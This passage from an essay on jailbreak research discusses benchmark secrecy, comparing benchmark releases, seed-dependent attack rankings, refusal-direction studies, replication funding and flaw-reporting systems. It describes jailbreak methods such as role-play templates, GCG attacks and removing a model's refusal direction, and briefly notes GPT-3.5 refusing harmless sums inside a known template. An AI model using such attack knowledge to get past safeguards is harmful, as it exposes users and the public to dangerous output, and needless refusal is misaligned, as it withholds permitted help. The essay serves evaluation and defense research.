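Keeping the attacks secret may also protect less than it seems to, because they all come from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions. The plain requests come from a public practice set. Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt eight attacks from papers alone, and its code is public. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier. An attacker who obtained the MLCommons files would mainly gain finished, tested prompts and a record of which ones work on which model.

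Whether to keep test material secret depends on what the test is for. If a benchmark ranks current models, its prompts have to stay secret, or the ranking will soon reward training on the test. A paper that claims a new attack or defense works should release its test material, because other researchers can't check or build on the claim without it. The case for a secret judge is weakest when its errors are above target, since outside researchers might help find out why. MLCommons could let them submit sample answers and receive verdicts without revealing the judge's instructions, although it would have to limit the number of submissions to prevent tuning.

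Benchmark maintainers could also release old prompts to vetted researchers after replacing them. By then developers would gain little by training on them, and researchers could check the earlier scores. The most dangerous prompts should still stay private, because an old prompt may keep working on models that people have downloaded.

### Linking one release to the next

A benchmark has to stay the same for people to compare this year's models with last year's. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says this is why widely used benchmarks are hard to abandon, even when they are poor. But a jailbreak benchmark that never changes soon tests models on attacks their developers have already blocked, so its scores improve even though it doesn't measure new attacks.

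Artificial Analysis keeps its benchmark's launch results on a fixed page and puts newer models on a live leaderboard. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new model release, gives at least some of the benchmarks version numbers, and publishes a changelog. It collects new attacks through public competitions, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. Fang and colleagues plan numbered releases of their harness, with tests to check that old results stay comparable after the code changes.

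Readers can tell from version numbers that two scores aren't directly comparable, but they still lack a fair comparison. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, jailbreaks made text models less safe by an average of 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models have improved, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. According to MLCommons, none of the 39 models in version 0.5 scored as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. In version 1.0, three of eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on the ordinary test, but these results aren't directly comparable with version 0.5 either, for the same reasons.

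MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* removed the models' names, so outsiders can't fix the comparison between releases by looking for models that appear in both. The next release, version 1.1, could also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because the team plans new requests, a new judge, more attacks and a different way of choosing models.

Running part of the old test alongside the new one would link the two. In this invented example, the second release has harder attacks:

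| Model | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, older | 30% | 45% |
| Model B, older | 20% | 32% |
| Model C, new | not run | 24% |

On the second release, Model B scores 32% and Model C scores 24%, so the new model is harder to jailbreak. Comparing Model C's 24% with Model B's published 20%, which came from the first release, would suggest the opposite. The two older models' scores also give a rough conversion between releases. On the logit scale used earlier for exam scores, both rise by about 0.64, so Model C would probably have scored about 14% on the first release. That estimate assumes the new attacks are harder for Model C to resist by the same amount, and two older models aren't enough to establish that.

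Open-weight models are the best ones to carry over from one release to the next, because a commercial model may change or shut down in between. They also help check the harness. If a saved model gets a different score on the same prompts with the same software and settings, the cause must be the judge or chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a false rise in the score from 20% to 25%, a benchmark would need about 1,100 answers per release, if the answers were independent. It would need more if it reused a small set of requests.

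Every other part of a benchmark that changes also needs its own overlap between versions. Keeping some old attacks and reporting their results separately shows how much of a new score comes from the new attacks. Having the old and new judges score the same saved answers separates the effect of the judge from that of the models. MLCommons keeps its prompts and answers, so it could do this for version 1.1 without publishing either.

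The old attacks become unreliable for comparing model versions if developers have trained on them. A new model might then refuse the familiar prompts but fail on close variations, so the measured attack success rate would fall without a general gain in safety. A benchmark team can test for this by writing fresh prompts with the same methods and running both sets on each new model. If the old prompts succeed much less often than the fresh ones on a new model, but both sets did equally well on the saved open-weight models, the new model has probably learned to recognize the old set.

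## Which findings can build on one another

Linking one benchmark release to the next takes years of steady work, but some jailbreak findings don't need it. How much upkeep a finding needs depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of a new version |
|---|---|---|
| This version could be jailbroken | one harmful answer that people have checked, with the version and date | none, though the new version may behave differently |
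| Attack A beats attack B | both attacks on several models, with the same requests, tries and judge | can reverse the order |
| Defense D works | success rates with and without D, under attacks adapted to D | can change the gain, so D needs a new test |
| Models are getting safer | old and fresh attacks on every version, scored by the same judge | adds a point that someone has to measure |
| This weakness has this cause | an experiment that alters the suspected cause and changes the behavior | may leave the cause in place, move it or remove it |

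The AIM template no longer works and OpenAI has retired the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, but it is still true that a simple role-play could jailbreak that snapshot. Anyone who argues that safety training at the time was adequate has to explain that result.

A finding that a particular model version can be jailbroken lasts because it is narrow. A single success doesn't show how often an attack works or whether it works on newer models. It is much harder to support the claim that a version can't be jailbroken, because that claim covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

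### Rankings after a new training run

Attacks can rank differently even on models trained with the same recipe. Developers first pretrain a chat model on a huge body of text, then post-train it, which includes safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 sets of pretraining data and pretrained three models on each, changing only the random seed. They then made two post-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150. They sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every post-trained model 20 times and measured how often each model failed to refuse.

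Two models from one pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. Models from separate runs on the same data correlated at only 0.811, hardly better than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. The ranking of 91 attack templates changed accordingly:

| Result on one model | Changed after new post-training | Changed after a new pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
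| One template is the best of the 91 | 33% | 73% |
| One template leads another by 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| One template leads another by more than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

If a paper tests two templates on one model and finds a 15-point gap, there is therefore about a one-in-four chance that the order would reverse on a model that differs only by random variation in pretraining. The middle column is probably a best case for real updates, since companies change much more than the order of the training examples.

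These models had at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and each template's score came from only 5 to 24 prompts. The judge also missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered its estimate of the average failure rate from 53% to about 28%. But when two of the researchers themselves labeled 1,200 answers from four models, the results for models from the same pretraining run still matched more closely than those for models from separate runs.

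Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. The new models matched the original's failures only slightly better than models from a different seed did, probably because tiny differences in how chips do calculations build up during training. If the same holds for large models, a company that deleted a retired model's weights couldn't recreate the old jailbreak target by retraining it.

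Random variation between training runs also affects claims about trends. When Chang and colleagues compared two data sets using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23% of the time. A single model's average failure rate had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 10 points between two models could be due to chance. Someone choosing a product can ignore this variation, because the product comes from one particular run, but it matters to anyone who claims that a new training method made the model safer. The variation is too small to explain the largest drops, such as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in Jailbreak Foundry.

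### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation for why results in this field don't build on one another. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they compare attacks on language models with an older problem, in which an attacker slightly alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it.

Attacks on image classifiers were easy to define. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the attack succeeded if the classifier mislabeled the image. Jailbreaks have no agreed limit on the input and no formal definition of harm. It is also unclear which successes should count, since a model that repeats harmful text the attacker supplied hasn't revealed a new weakness.

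Jailbreaks are also harder to solve than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can improve an altered image in small steps by following the classifier's error, but text can't be changed that gradually, and automated searches often do little better than random guessing. Rando and colleagues point out that people still find the strongest attacks, as they did when they beat every defense in the competition. Defenders therefore can't generate worst-case attacks automatically, either for training or for testing.

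The judges used in evaluations are unreliable, and a defense can benefit from a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. If the defense's output filter resembles the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have flagged and let through the harmful answers the judge misses, so the defense will get a near-perfect score.

Changes to commercial systems make evaluation harder still. Companies often don't report their updates, and outsiders have to test a whole system of models and filters at once. Rando and colleagues conclude that reproducing results or comparing methods becomes "nearly impossible". That is too strong for models that are still available, since most of Jailbreak Foundry's reruns came close to the published rates, but it is fair once a model has changed or is no longer available.

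They recommend that each paper state whether it addresses real-world security or aims at scientific understanding. A paper about real-world security can be useful even if its problem is poorly defined, as long as the possible harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a narrow problem with formal rules. They mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as one such problem the field could have defined.

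This advice suits the different kinds of claims. Showing that a current product can be jailbroken helps security and needs little more than a careful record. Rankings and general claims about defenses are scientific, and researchers could build on them if everyone used the same archived model and limits on the attacker. However, the narrow problem may have little to do with real attacks. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, so a precise definition doesn't guarantee a solution.

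### When decay is a repair

A jailbreak that stops working may be good news. Researchers report attacks so that companies will fix them, and if an attack's success rate never fell, that would mean nobody had acted on the report. In an earlier version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando and colleagues call updates that fix attacks "clearly beneficial" for users, but object that they make progress harder for researchers to track.

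However, a company can block a prompt without removing the weakness behind it. Outsiders can get some idea of which has happened by running three tests on the new version:

| Old prompt | Reworded prompt | Fresh search with the same method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | works | works | the company blocked that wording |
| fails | fails | works | the company blocked that type of prompt |
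| fails | fails | fails, even with a bigger budget and a stronger attacker | the weakness is smaller or gone |

Most published evidence does not meet the standard in the last row. GPT-3.5 refused even harmless sums inside a known template, which suggested only that it recognized the template. JARC kept about half its success rate on a newer model after its creators had reported the attack.

Even with all three tests, researchers can't tell whether the company retrained the model or put a filter in front of it. If it added a filter, a later change to that filter could bring the weakness back. The company could check by rerunning the attack with its filters off, but outsiders can't do this on a commercial system.

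Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that security against the worst attacks has "barely improved". The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, which supports their claim if the measure is whether anyone can break a model at all. But security seems to have improved if the measure is effort, at least for biological misuse, where the institute's expert needed minutes to break one model and hours to break a later one. Companies seem to have done more in that area than block familiar prompts.

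### Causes found inside open-weight models

An explanation of why jailbreaks work could outlast any particular prompt. The best-studied candidate involves the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to be stronger when the model is about to refuse. Removing this pattern makes some models answer harmful requests.

Post-training creates most of a model's refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the refusal direction in a finished model with the nearest equivalent before post-training and found a similarity of about 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Once the direction exists, it can be quite stable. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) studied the OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. It found a working refusal direction after the first stage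 of post-training, and the directions in later versions pointed almost the same way.

Further training can change where in a model researchers find the refusal direction, but the original direction can still be useful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) studied a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the original model's refusal direction at the new location cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%.

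A single direction may not fully explain refusal, though. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports three models trained with its own method, each with four to six directions that could independently cause refusals. The researchers found these directions at different stages of training, and they still worked in the finished models.

Results are less consistent between model families. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction made Command-R, Mistral and Llama models refuse harmful requests less often, but made Qwen and Gemma models refuse more often. More encouragingly, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) translated a refusal direction from a standard language model into Mamba, a model with a very different design, and found that removing the translated direction made jailbreaks succeed. The best place to read the direction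 still depended on the model's design.

Knowing how a model refuses doesn't explain why a given attack gets past the refusal. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open-weight models. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attack would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% on three of the models. On unfamiliar types they often did worse than guessing, except on the one model without safety training. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit different weaknesses, and explaining one may not help much in explaining another.

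A cause found in one model is most likely to hold for later versions that share its pretraining. Outsiders can't check this for commercial models, because doing so requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Who pays for repeated measurements

Rankings, defense claims and trends all depend on researchers repeating old work, which earns them little credit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned rival. He explained the error on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value one. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, they propose that the main conferences review and publish such corrections alongside new research.

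A track like that would suit cases where the original test was weak, such as JBShield's 0% result. It fits ordinary decay less well. If an attack's success rate falls from 40% to 12% when it is rerun on a newer model, there is nothing to refute, and reviewers might find the result uninteresting.

Direct funding could pay for these routine reruns. On the forum LessWrong, zroe1 estimated that a small early-career team could check most of the important AI safety papers for about $200,000 a year, and that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid one paper's results are. At that pace, two people working full time could check 160 to 400 papers a year. But computing could push the cost above $200,000. A single ambitious replication could require thousands of dollars of computing, according to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a paid replication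 team. At $2,000 each, computing for 160 papers would cost $320,000.

The plan would choose papers by their influence, how much other research depends on them, how likely they are to fail to replicate, the cost of replication, and how recent they are. For jailbreak papers, it should also consider when the target model will be shut down, since a team that waits may no longer be able to test it. One commenter objected that AI companies probably replicate the most useful results already. The plan's author doubted this and replied that unpublished replications don't help anyone outside the companies.

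### A common format for reporting flaws

Better jailbreak reports would also make later findings easier to connect. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had a field only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Later researchers need the same details as developers, who told the team that they also need the version and the access channel, such as a website or an API.

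FLARE-AI, the team's own reporting system, has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and turns the answers into a machine-readable file. The reporter can send this file to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. This matters for jailbreaks because one attack often works on several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement, in which organizations subscribe to reports about particular models or types of harm. It also calls for legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

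A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports it sends. Its creators haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

These reports would need more detail from developers before readers could tell whether a fix repaired the underlying weakness or only blocked one prompt. Developers could record the date of the fix, whether they changed the model or a filter, and whether reworded versions of the attack still worked, without publishing the prompt.
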